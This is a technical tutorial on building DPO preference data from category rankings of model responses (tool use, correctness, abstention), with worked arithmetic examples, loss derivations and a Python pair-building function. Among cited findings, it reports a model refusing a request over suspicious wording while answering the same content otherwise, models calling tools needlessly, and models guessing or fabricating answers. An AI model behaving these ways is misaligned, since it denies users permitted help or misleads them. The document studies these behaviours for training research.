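# Turning a Ranking of Response Categories into Preference Training Data

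## What is a ranking of response categories, and how does a model learn from it?

A language model produces text by sampling, so asking it the same question eight times can produce eight different responses, some right and some wrong. In preference training, developers collect several responses to a question, mark some as better than others, and adjust the model so that the better ones become more likely relative to the worse ones. The marks can come from people who read the responses or from a category ranking, which is a fixed order of kinds of response, with each response ranked by its kind. For example, "correct beats incorrect" is a category ranking with two categories.

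Orders with more categories are useful when a model can call tools, meaning outside programs such as a calculator or a search engine. Take a small model with a calculator and the question "What is 235 × 48?", which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, give as an example of a sum easy enough to do directly. Suppose that eight samples come out like this:

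| Response | Calculator call | Final answer | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 11,280 | NC |
| 2 | none | 11,280 | NC |
| 3 | none | 11,280 | NC |
| 4 | 235 × 48 | 11,280 | TC |
| 5 | 235 × 48 | 11,280 | TC |
| 6 | none | 10,280 | NW |
| 7 | none | 11,240 | NW |
| 8 | 235 × 84 | 19,740 | TW |

NC stands for correct without a tool, TC for correct with a tool, NW for incorrect without a tool and TW for incorrect with a tool. In response 6 the model dropped a carry; in response 8 it typed the wrong number into the calculator, which then multiplied faultlessly. The three-category ranking puts NC above TC above incorrect, with NW and TW counted as one category. Responses 1 to 3 therefore beat 4 and 5, which beat 6 to 8. Nothing orders the responses inside a category. (A four-category ranking, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language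 Models*, published, also puts NW above TW.)

Sorting the responses requires knowing whether the model used a tool in each one and whether its answer was correct. Tool use is recorded. For example, Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool* shows that a response contains a separate block for each search and a count of searches. A developer can switch off the blocks for searches that the model ran from inside its own code, but should leave them on if a script will sort the responses. Correctness has to be checked, and for arithmetic a few lines of code are enough. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, scored all their calculator tasks by exact match with the true answer. They used another language model to judge answers to their search questions, which either had no single right string or had short answers with many acceptable wordings.

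The construction also applies to criteria other than cost. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024) ranks correct tool calls above "indecisive" actions, such as giving up or asking the user to clarify, and those above calls the model has made up.

### Why anyone ranks tool use

Tool calls take time, and some also cost money. As of November 2026, web search costs $10 per thousand searches in both Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, plus a charge for the retrieved text that the model reads. The search fee of one cent is small for a single question but adds up for an agent that searches at every step. A calculator on the developer's own machine has no fee, but using it still takes time because the model has to write the call, wait for the result and then use it in an answer.

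The stronger reason is that models call tools when they don't need to. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool overuse and defines it as using an external tool for a task the model could have completed from its own knowledge. The overuse rate is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without tools but still calls a tool for when it has one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate exceeded 50% on GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems. In the running example, responses 4 and 5 are plausible cases of overuse, since the model can evidently reach 11,280 without a tool at least some of the time.

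Newer models also call tools unnecessarily. Sun and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B 750 easy tasks with no instruction about when to use tools, and it made 1,482 tool calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had each model try GSM8K questions eight times without tools and kept those it got right at least half the time. When they then gave the models a Python interpreter, accuracy on these questions fell from about 98% to 86% for Gemini 3 and from 99% to 95% for GPT-5.2. Some of the fall is probably an artefact of choosing questions on which the tool-free attempts had gone well, since a second round of attempts would have scored a little lower even without a tool. But this is unlikely to explain all twelve points for Gemini 3.

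Tools can still improve answers. On a task of describing people and things that real users had asked about, Wu and colleagues found that forcing the open model GPT-OSS-120B to search every time raised its score from 0.61 to 0.76. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 both with no search and when it could decide whether to search, which it did on 32% of the questions. Choosing the better of these two outcomes for each question in hindsight would have given 0.94, with searches on 39%. That 0.94 is inflated, because choosing in hindsight also benefits from lucky answers. Still, GPT-5.5's main problem seems to have been searching on the wrong questions, rather than searching too often. Because searching can help, the three-category ranking places TC above incorrect instead of simply penalising tool use.

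A developer could also tell the model to use tools sparingly. Sun and colleagues tried this, and the results depended on the model. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy. Qwen3-4B skipped useful calls along with useless ones, and it lost about two and a half times as much accuracy per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones. Training on examples is meant to teach the model to skip only the useless calls.

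### From a pair to a loss

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses to it, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Responses 1 and 4 make a pair, with response 1 chosen because NC ranks above TC. Responses 4 and 6 make another, with response 4 chosen.

To learn from pairs, a trainer needs some link between how good responses are and which one wins. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ to

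$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference of scores matters. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the better one 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. (The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to rankings of more than two responses.)

The older way to use this formula has two stages. A trainer first fits a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs the score, so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. The trainer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training.

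Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, begins from the same goal: maximise the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

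$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term drops out when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other. What is left of the score, $\beta$ times the log ratio, is the implicit reward. Call it $u$:

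$$u(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability for the same response. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the starting model. Training minimises the average of $L$ over all pairs.

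This example uses made-up numbers for the pair of response 1 (chosen) and response 4 (rejected), with $\beta$ = 0.1. The starting model gives response 1 a log-probability of −50, and response 4 one of −35. Response 1 is longer because it spells out its working, so its log-probability is lower. Before training, both log ratios are zero, and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.69. After some training, the log-probabilities are −48 and −43. The implicit reward is then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for response 1 and 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8 for response 4. The margin between them is 1.0, so the loss falls to −log σ(1.0), or about 0.31.

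The loss has more than halved, but the model still gives response 4 about 150 times ($e^5$) the probability of response 1. DPO compares each response's probability with its starting value, so a pair can count as well learned while the model keeps using the calculator.

### What one training step does

Write $m$ for the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its slope with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin in turn depends on the parameters only through the two log-probabilities under $\pi_\theta$, because the starting model is frozen. Multiplying the two parts together gives the gradient:

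$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes up the probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the size of the update. It is 0.73 when the model ranks the pair incorrectly with a margin of −1, 0.27 at a margin of +1, and close to zero at a large positive margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

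At the first step, the model being trained is identical to the starting model, so every log ratio and every margin is zero. Every pair therefore has the same factor, σ(0) = 1/2, whether it compares NC with TC or TC with a wrong answer. The loss doesn't account for a mistake being worse than an unneeded calculator call, so at the outset the number of pairs of each kind determines how much weight that kind of comparison has.

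Training on a pair pushes the chosen response up, but that response can still become less likely. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, the loss constrains only the margin between the two responses, which also grows when both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for the small model GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones. A thousand passes is far more than normal, but the effect also appears within the first few. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. In the calculator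 example, training on "response 1 beats response 4" can therefore make the model less likely to write either response, with the lost probability going to text that appears in no pair.

### A rule and a noisy judgement

DPO was built for human judgements, which are noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and made the same choice in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). That is the rate we would expect if each person favoured one response in every pair and picked it with 80% probability, independently each time. Annotators also disagree with each other. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of close to 80% and treats that as high.

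A category ranking is a rule, so NC beats TC on every question, and repeating the comparison gives the same label unless the checker or the transcript was wrong. This consistency affects where training stops. If a share $p$ of the labels on a pair favours $y_w$, the average slope of the loss is $\sigma(m) - p$, which reaches zero when $\sigma(m) = p$. For $p$ = 0.8 that happens at a margin of about 1.4, where the pushes from agreeing and disagreeing labels cancel. For $p$ = 1 the slope doesn't reach zero at any finite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always wins, Bradley-Terry needs an infinite gap in scores, and the optimal model gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. The optimal model for the pairs in the running example would therefore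 never write response 4 or 5.

In practice training ends long before that, and the push weakens as the margin grows. But the stopping point then depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and less on $\beta$ than the theory suggests. Human data can have this problem too. Most datasets hold a single label per pair, and as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note, a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. Human labels soften the push only where similar pairs have opposite labels, which never happens when category labels are applied correctly.

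A numeric reward also sets the size of the gap between responses, while the ranking gives only their order. Xu and colleagues give a correct answer a score of 1 and subtract 0.2 for using a calculator, while Zeng and colleagues subtract 0.05 for each tool call in a correct response. Under Xu and colleagues' scores, response 1 beats response 4 by 0.2, and response 4 beats response 6 by 0.8.

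## How is the order of the categories fixed, and what if two cannot be compared?

The four categories come from crossing two criteria, whether the answer is correct and whether the model used a tool:

| | No tool | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | NC | TC |
| Incorrect | NW | TW |

A developer who wants correct answers and few tool calls can order most of this grid without deciding which matters more. One category outranks another if it is no worse on either criterion and better on at least one. NC therefore outranks the other three categories and TW ranks below them, which settles five of the six comparisons. TC and NW remain incomparable because TC has the right answer but NW made no tool call.

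The eight responses to "What is 235 × 48?" form 28 pairs. The rule orders 19 of them, and five contain two responses from the same category. Each of the remaining four pairs a correct response that used the calculator (4 or 5) with a wrong one that used no tool (6 or 7). The two criteria don't order these pairs because they don't specify how much a correct answer is worth compared with a tool call, although almost everyone would put the correct answer first if the calculator were free.

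Two categories can be incomparable without being equally good. Suppose we count tool calls, so that a correct answer after one call beats a correct answer after two, and both are incomparable with NW. If "incomparable" meant "equally good", both answers would be as good as NW and therefore as good as each other, but the first is better. The difference matters in training because some losses can use ties, whereas an incomparable pair gives the trainer nothing to learn from.

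The three-category ranking departs from this rule by putting TC above NW and by leaving NW and TW unordered. A reasonable argument for dropping the order between NW and TW is that, on a sum too hard to do unaided, a model that uses the calculator but mistypes a digit has arguably made a better decision than one that guesses. Training on a pair with NW chosen over TW encourages guessing. The argument for keeping the order is that a tool call that ends in a wrong answer uses extra resources without any benefit.

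### Putting a price on the tool call

Xu and colleagues begin with two inequalities: correct responses score above incorrect ones, and responses without a tool score above those with one. They combine these into the four-category ranking. Taken literally, the inequalities contradict each other on TC and NW, so the combination works only if correctness takes priority. Their utility function makes that priority explicit:

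$$U(y) = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tool used}].$$

Each indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the tool cost.

| Category | Utility | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TC | 1 − α | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| NW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TW | −α | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

TC scores $1-\alpha$ more than NW, so it ranks higher whenever $\alpha$ is below 1. The order within each of the other five pairs is the same for any positive $\alpha$. Every value between 0 and 1 therefore gives the order NC, TC, NW, TW. At exactly 1, TC and NW tie, and above 1 they swap, giving NC, NW, TC, TW. That order would be right if avoiding a call mattered more than getting a correct answer.

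Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for a search engine and 0.6 for consulting a stronger reasoning model. All three values give the same ranking, so a developer who built pairs from the ranking would label them identically for the cheap tool and the expensive one. For Llama-3.1-8B, average utilities (times 100) were as follows:

| Task and tool | α | Never call | Always call | Model decides, untrained | Best trained version |
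|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, calculator | 0.2 | 63.0 | 79.0 | 75.3 | 87.7 |
| Trivia questions, search | 0.4 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 74.2 |
| Competition mathematics, reasoning model | 0.6 | 51.4 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 59.8 |

In the last row, always calling the reasoning model raised accuracy from 51.4% to 96.2%, but it still scored worse than never calling it because the gain of 44.8 points was smaller than the 60-point penalty. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, always calling would have scored 76.2, well above the 51.4 for never calling. The result therefore depends heavily on $\alpha$, which Xu and colleagues chose by a rough judgement of computing cost and delay.

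Xu and colleagues built no preference pairs, so these results aren't evidence that the four-category ranking works as preference data. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given target responses. They sampled the model's own answers to each question and computed the share that were right. If that share was above a threshold, the target was a direct answer, and if it was below, the target was a tool call. Changing $\alpha$ changes the threshold, so the model has to be trained again. A second version avoids this by training the model to give a confidence score with its answer, so that the developer can set the threshold afterwards. This version did best on all three tasks for the other model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B. When the team estimated the model's knowledge from agreement among its samples instead of from correctness labels, Llama's best arithmetic utility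 fell from 87.7 to 78.4, slightly below that of always calling the tool.

A threshold and a category ranking can also disagree about the same question. The usual rule for costly tools, as Wu and colleagues state it, is to call when the expected gain exceeds the cost. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the calculator led to a right answer 99% of the time, so at $\alpha$ = 0.2 the rule favors a call whenever the model's accuracy without the tool is below 79%. In the running example, 235 × 48, three of the five tool-free responses are right. That gives a rough accuracy estimate of 60%, so the threshold method would teach the model to use the calculator. The category ranking, however, puts responses 1 to 3 above 4 and 5, because it depends only on how each response turned out.

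### Letting the first difference decide

A developer can put the criteria in order of priority instead of setting a rate for trading one against another. The response that does better on the first criterion where the two differ then ranks higher. This rule is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs. With correctness first and tool use second, it gives the four-category ranking. In the running example, 15 pairs are ordered by correctness, eight are ordered by tool use, and five stay tied.

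For two yes-or-no criteria, the lexicographic rule gives the same order as any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The two approaches can differ when tool use is a count. With a penalty of 0.2 per call, a correct answer after six calls has a utility of −0.2 and ranks below a wrong answer with no calls. The lexicographic rule ranks the correct answer higher however many calls it took.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, applied a rule of this kind to legal questions. They took 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and gave each to four models in six versions. Every version came with ten passages of legal text. In three versions these included the passage that supports the answer, and in the other three it was missing. A judge model then labelled the 2,400 responses on four criteria, in this order:

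1. Answer behaviour: whether the response attempts an answer or abstains.
2. Faithfulness: whether the passages support what it states.
3. Correctness: whether it reaches the same conclusion as the reference answer.
4. Completeness: whether it includes the essential conditions and exceptions.

When the supporting passage was present, attempting an answer ranked above abstaining, and the later criteria decided between attempts. When the passage was missing, only answer behaviour counted, and abstaining ranked above attempting.

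Four responses to each of 600 question versions give 3,600 comparisons. Franzone and colleagues discarded 2,380 as ties and kept 1,220 pairs. Answer behaviour decided 957 of those, faithfulness 169, correctness 56 and completeness 38. Lexicographic rules generally have this drawback, because a criterion near the bottom decides a pair only when every criterion above it ties, which leaves few pairs for learning it. The shortage of completeness pairs seems to have done some harm. When the team reviewed 40 errors that their best model made on a separate, general-purpose test, they found that it had preferred the less complete answer in 55% of them, which they attribute to this shortage.

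Putting answer behaviour first also means that, when the supporting passage is present, a wrong answer that contradicts it ranks above an honest "the context is insufficient". Such cases were probably uncommon, since the judge rated 86% of attempted answers as fully supported, but I would not copy that part of the order without a reason.

Response length was also a problem. When an attempt was preferred to an abstention, the chosen response averaged 94 tokens (word pieces) and the rejected one 11. When an abstention was preferred, the chosen response averaged 12 tokens and the rejected one 104. DPO uses summed log-probabilities, which fall with every extra token, so length can outweigh the intended difference. Franzone and colleagues rewrote the short responses to make the lengths more even. An 8-billion-parameter model picked the better response in 59.3% of test pairs before training, 61.9%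 after training on the original pairs, and 81.8% after training on the rewritten ones.

Length probably doesn't explain all of that gain, since the rewriting changed more than length. In pairs where an answer had been preferred to a short refusal, the rewriting replaced the refusal with a confident answer from general knowledge that ignored the passages. These pairs made up half of the data, and after the change they no longer compared answering with abstaining. The test pairs were rewritten in the same way.

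To check the labels, the team had three other judge models label every response and rebuilt the pairs. Of the 1,220 pairs, 1,119 (91.7%) kept their direction and 15 reversed; the rest presumably became ties. Pairs decided by answer behaviour kept their direction 99.8% of the time, which implies a rate of only about 62% for the 263 pairs decided by the other three criteria. Criteria based on a recorded tool call or an exactly checkable sum should be about as reliable as answer behaviour, but those that a judge model must interpret may be less reliable. Agreement among judge models also doesn't replace a lawyer's opinion.

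### Where "I don't know" belongs

None of the eight responses to 235 × 48 abstains, but some responses to harder questions would, and the grid has no natural cell for them. An abstention isn't a correct answer, so under a strict reading it belongs with NW. *Jais 3* is one of the model reports that object to this placement.

 

As *Jais 3* (2026) points out, most benchmarks give credit only for correct answers, so a model can score higher by guessing than by abstaining. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, so such scoring would rate them equally. But Llama made up its answer in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

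The usual remedy is to place abstention between correct and incorrect. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* does this for single steps of a task, ranking indecisive actions, which include switching to other tools, between correct and hallucinated calls. The researchers sampled several responses at each step, had GPT-4o sort them into the three categories, and formed pairs from every combination of two categories. This gave 14,000 to 19,000 pairs per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning on examples of indecisive actions cut the share of hallucinated tool calls from 50.8% to 23.4%, and DPO on the pairs then cut it to 14.6%. The share of tasks passed without hallucinated results rose from 65.3% to 69.6% and then to 77.2%. The test suited the method, since 610 of its 958 tasks were designed to be unsolvable. GPT-4o, which had sorted the training responses, also graded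 the test.

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) further divides correct answers by how informative they are. Asked where Barack Obama was born, a model can truthfully name the hospital, the city or the country. The most informative answers form level 1, and an answer at level $j$ earns $1/\sqrt{j}$. An abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer −1, so even a vague correct answer outranks "I don't know". After training with this order, Llama-3.1-8B answered 47.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly, down from 53.5%. Its wrong answers fell much more, from 46.5% to about 20%, and it abstained on the remaining questions. Cohen and colleagues note that the method can teach a model to abstain where it had a partly correct answer, and that the model may have learned to treat longer answers as more informative.

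Abstention can also tie with a correct answer for the top rank. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that always abstained would earn the full reward, so the method relies on a penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent this. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in the factual dataset PopQA, mostly ones it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

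These scoring schemes differ widely in how likely an answer must be to be right before a model should guess. Under InFact's scores, a level-1 answer is worth attempting when the chance of being right exceeds 50%, and a level-4 answer, which earns only 0.5, when it exceeds 67%. The tool-reliability study evaluates its models with 20 points for success, 0 for failure and −10 for a hallucination, which puts the break-even point at 33% if every failed attempt is a hallucination. When abstention earns as much as a correct answer, guessing never raises the expected score. The order "correct, abstain, incorrect" fits both of the first two schemes, so the order alone doesn't determine the break-even point.

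### When the order depends on the question

"I don't know" is a poor reply to 235 × 48 when a calculator is available, but a good reply to "What is 235 times my house number?" A fixed order that puts correct answers first and abstentions second can handle both questions. A response to the second question can be correct only by luck, so the top category is almost always empty and abstention is the best category left. The legal study needed to reverse its order because its first criterion was whether a response attempted an answer, not whether the answer was correct. It also needed to because, without a supporting passage, its rule prefers an abstention even to an answer that happens to be correct.

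Safety training offers an older example of an order that changes with the prompt. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that OpenAI used to sort responses into ideal, less good and unacceptable. If a request called for refusal, a polite refusal was ideal, a judgemental one less good, and compliance unacceptable, but refusing a harmless request was unacceptable. The method therefore depended on identifying the right type of response to each prompt, and a mistake there could reverse the order.

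OpenAI later moved away from the strict choice between refusing and complying. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, found that choice brittle. The older model o3 answered one request but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. For GPT-5, they scored each response's helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two scores. An unsafe response then scores 0 however helpful it is, and a refusal can score well if it offers useful alternatives. Tool use can be scored in a similar way, by multiplying a response's correctness (1 or 0) by $1-\alpha$ if it used a tool. NC then scores 1, TC scores $1-\alpha$, and NW and TW both score 0, which gives the three-category ranking.

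### What to do with an incomparable pair

The simplest option is to make no pair from TC and NW. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it is probably the worst option for tool use. Of the four comparisons between a tool response and a tool-free one, three favour the tool-free response (NC over TC, NC over TW and NW over TW), and only TC over NW favours the tool. Without it, no pair would train the model to call a tool where it would otherwise fail. For example, a sum that the model always gets wrong unaided and always gets right with the calculator would yield no pairs.

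Adding a criterion, such as whether the response leaves the user with a false belief, can't settle the order if a category must be no worse on every criterion to rank higher. TC would still be worse on tool use, and extra criteria can only make more categories incomparable. The new criterion would have to take priority over tool use, which is itself a choice the developer must make. It would also need its own labels, which may be as unreliable as those for the lower criteria in the legal study.

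An exchange rate such as $\alpha$ decides every comparison and makes the choice explicit. But someone has to justify the number, and it may differ between tools and users. If the developer needs only a ranking, it is enough to decide whether $\alpha$ is above or below 1.

The last option is to keep separate datasets for correctness and tool cost, so the developer can change the balance between them without relabelling. But response 4 beats response 6 in the correctness dataset and loses to it in the cost dataset. If a trainer mixes the two equally, the opposing labels cancel and the model learns a margin of zero, which is a tie. With three correctness labels for every cost label, it learns a margin of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of response 4. The mixing ratio therefore sets the exchange rate between correctness and tool cost, but it is harder to interpret than a rate stated explicitly.

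Having a language model judge the pair doesn't avoid the choice either. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when the information given leaves a preference open, models tend to fill the gap with assumptions such as lexicographic tie-breaking. Offering them an explicit "uncertain" option stopped this in some settings but not in others.

Some annotation schemes let human raters decline to choose. In Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*,

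 raters said how much better one response was, on a scale with no midpoint, or marked that neither response was valid. The team removed a sample if even one rater did so. That option covers two bad responses, which is different from two responses that are good in different ways. Raters had no way to record the second case, or a tie. Where their averaged scores rounded to zero, the dataset lists the responses as equal, though on this scale that can happen only when raters preferred different responses. Wang and colleagues left these samples out when they trained their reward models.

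## Which pairs should be drawn from the ranking?

A category ranking decides which response wins each pair, but it leaves open which pairs to train on. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that the developer always chooses the prompts and the sources of the two responses, and only the preference label comes from outside. With a category ranking the developer also writes the rule for the labels, so the whole dataset is a design choice. The obvious schemes are:

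- **All cross-category pairs.** Pair every response with every response from a lower category.
- **Neighbouring categories only.** Pair NC with TC, and TC with incorrect, but never NC with incorrect.
- **Best against all others.** Take one response from the highest category present and pair it with every response from a lower one.
- **Best against worst.** Pair one response from the highest category present with one from the lowest.
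- **One random pair.** Draw a single pair from all the cross-category pairs.

We can compare them using two more problems alongside 235 × 48. For the harder problem, 4,837 × 962, suppose eight samples give 2 NC, 3 TC and 3 incorrect responses. For the easier problem, 15 × 12, suppose eight samples give 5 NC, 2 TC and 1 incorrect response. None of the incorrect responses to these two problems used the calculator.

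| Scheme | 235 × 48 (3 NC, 2 TC, 3 incorrect) | 4,837 × 962 (2, 3, 3) | 15 × 12 (5, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cross-category pairs | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Neighbouring categories only | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Best against all others | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Best against worst | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One random pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $a$ NC responses, $b$ TC responses and $c$ incorrect ones, the first scheme gives $ab + ac + bc$ pairs. For 235 × 48, it gives 6 pairs of NC over TC, 9 of NC over incorrect and 6 of TC over incorrect. In the same order, the harder problem gives 6, 6 and 9 pairs, and the easier one gives 10, 5 and 2.

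*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes labelling either one pair or all pairs per prompt as common practice. Labelling all pairs costs more when humans do it, but a category ranking needs no extra labelling because sorting eight responses labels all 28 pairs at once.

Developers usually pair the best response with the worst when the ranking comes from a reward model's fine-grained scores. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this pairing and cites earlier work in which five samples per prompt were enough for large gains. With only three ranks, the best and worst ranks usually each contain several responses, so the developer also needs a rule for choosing among them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule for ties in a judge model's scores. When several of the four responses to a prompt shared a score, the developers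 picked one of the best at random as chosen and up to two of the worst as rejected.

### Building the dataset

The following Python function draws up to `cap` pairs per prompt from the three-category ranking. It requires a function `sample`, which returns one response, and a function `category`, which assigns that response to one of the three categories.

```python
import random

RANK = {"NC": 0, "TC": 1, "NW": 2, "TW": 2}

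def build_pairs(prompts, n=8, cap=4):
    data = []
    for x in prompts:
        ys = [sample(x) for _ in range(n)]
        pairs = [(x, win, lose) for win in ys for lose in ys
                 if RANK[category(win)] < RANK[category(lose)]]
        random.shuffle(pairs)
        data += pairs[:cap]   # adds nothing if all ranks are equal
    return data
```

Setting the rank of TW to 3 gives the four-category ranking. A very large `cap` gives all cross-category pairs, and a `cap` of 1 gives one random pair.

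Any split into training and test data should be by prompt, since otherwise the same response can appear in both. The stored prompt should also match the one the model will see in use, including the tool descriptions. In the first version of *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), the training pairs had a bare system prompt while the deployed agent had a fuller one, and the agent's reward fell. The mismatch may not have caused the drop, but it is easy to avoid.

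### The middle category

NC responses are always the preferred response in a pair, and incorrect responses are always the rejected one. TC responses are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so the effect of training on them depends on how many pairs of each kind there are.

Since every pair has the same factor of 1/2 at the first step, adding up the DPO gradients over all pairs for one prompt gives each response's log-probability a push of

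$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(\text{pairs won} - \text{pairs lost}\big).$$

Each TC response beats the $c$ incorrect responses and loses to the $a$ NC ones, so its net push is proportional to $c - a$.

| Category | Won | Lost | Net | 235 × 48 | 4,837 × 962 | 15 × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | b + c | 0 | b + c | +5 | +6 | +3 |
| TC | c | a | c − a | 0 | +1 | −4 |
| Incorrect | 0 | a + b | −(a + b) | −5 | −5 | −7 |

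On the easy sum, a calculator response ranks below five tool-free answers and above only one wrong answer. On the hard sum, it ranks above more answers than it ranks below. The same fixed ranking therefore discourages calculator use where the model does well without it and encourages it where the model does badly, even though difficulty is not a factor in the ranking.

Only pairs between a tool response and a tool-free one affect the decision to call the tool. On the hard sum, 9 of these pairs favour the call and 6 oppose it, for a net of +3. On the easy sum, 2 favour it and 10 oppose it, for a net of −8. For 235 × 48, one of the wrong answers (response 8) used the calculator, which adds three pairs of NC over TW. That makes 4 pairs in favour and 9 against, so the net push on calling is −5, even though the push on TC responses is zero.

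These numbers apply only to the first step. Later, pairs with a large margin lose their weight. The model also uses the same parameters for every question, so it can learn to call selectively only if it can tell hard sums from easy ones. If it can't, it will learn the average over the dataset, and a dataset made mostly of easy questions will reduce calls on hard and easy sums alike.

The other schemes change the balance, sometimes by a lot:

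- Using neighbouring categories only leaves the net push on TC at $c - a$, since it removes only pairs of NC over incorrect. (It would give biased estimates if the aim were to recover Plackett-Luce scores from noisy rankings.)
- With best against all others, each TC response loses one pair and wins none whenever there is an NC response, so its push is −1 on all three sums, including the hard one. A TC response can win only if every tool-free attempt failed.
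- Best against worst leaves TC out whenever both NC and incorrect responses exist. The model then learns about the calculator on 235 × 48 only if the rejected response happens to be response 8.
- One random pair keeps the direction of the full scheme on average, with an expected push of +1/21 on the hard sum and −4/17 on the easy one. But each question now counts once.

Balancing the kinds of pair can erase the difference between easy and hard questions. If a developer takes one pair of each kind from every prompt that has all three categories, TC wins one pair and loses one on each of those prompts, regardless of difficulty. Only prompts with no NC responses, or with no incorrect ones, still make TC more or less likely.

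Balancing the two kinds of pairs over the whole dataset keeps the difference between the hard and easy sums. Together, the two sums give 16 pairs of NC over TC and 11 of TC over incorrect. Weighting the TC-over-incorrect pairs by 16/11 makes the totals equal, and the net push on a TC response becomes about +2.4 on the hard sum and −3.5 on the easy one. A random cap on pairs per prompt is the mildest change, because it limits how much each prompt counts without changing the expected mix of pairs.

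### Prompts that give no pairs, and prompts that give too many

If all eight responses fall into the same category, the ranking gives no preference pairs, and the usual practice is to drop the prompt. *BEACON* (2025) drops a prompt when all sampled responses get the same reward, and *RaTA-Tool* (2026), which trains a model to pick the right tool, drops one when all candidates tie.

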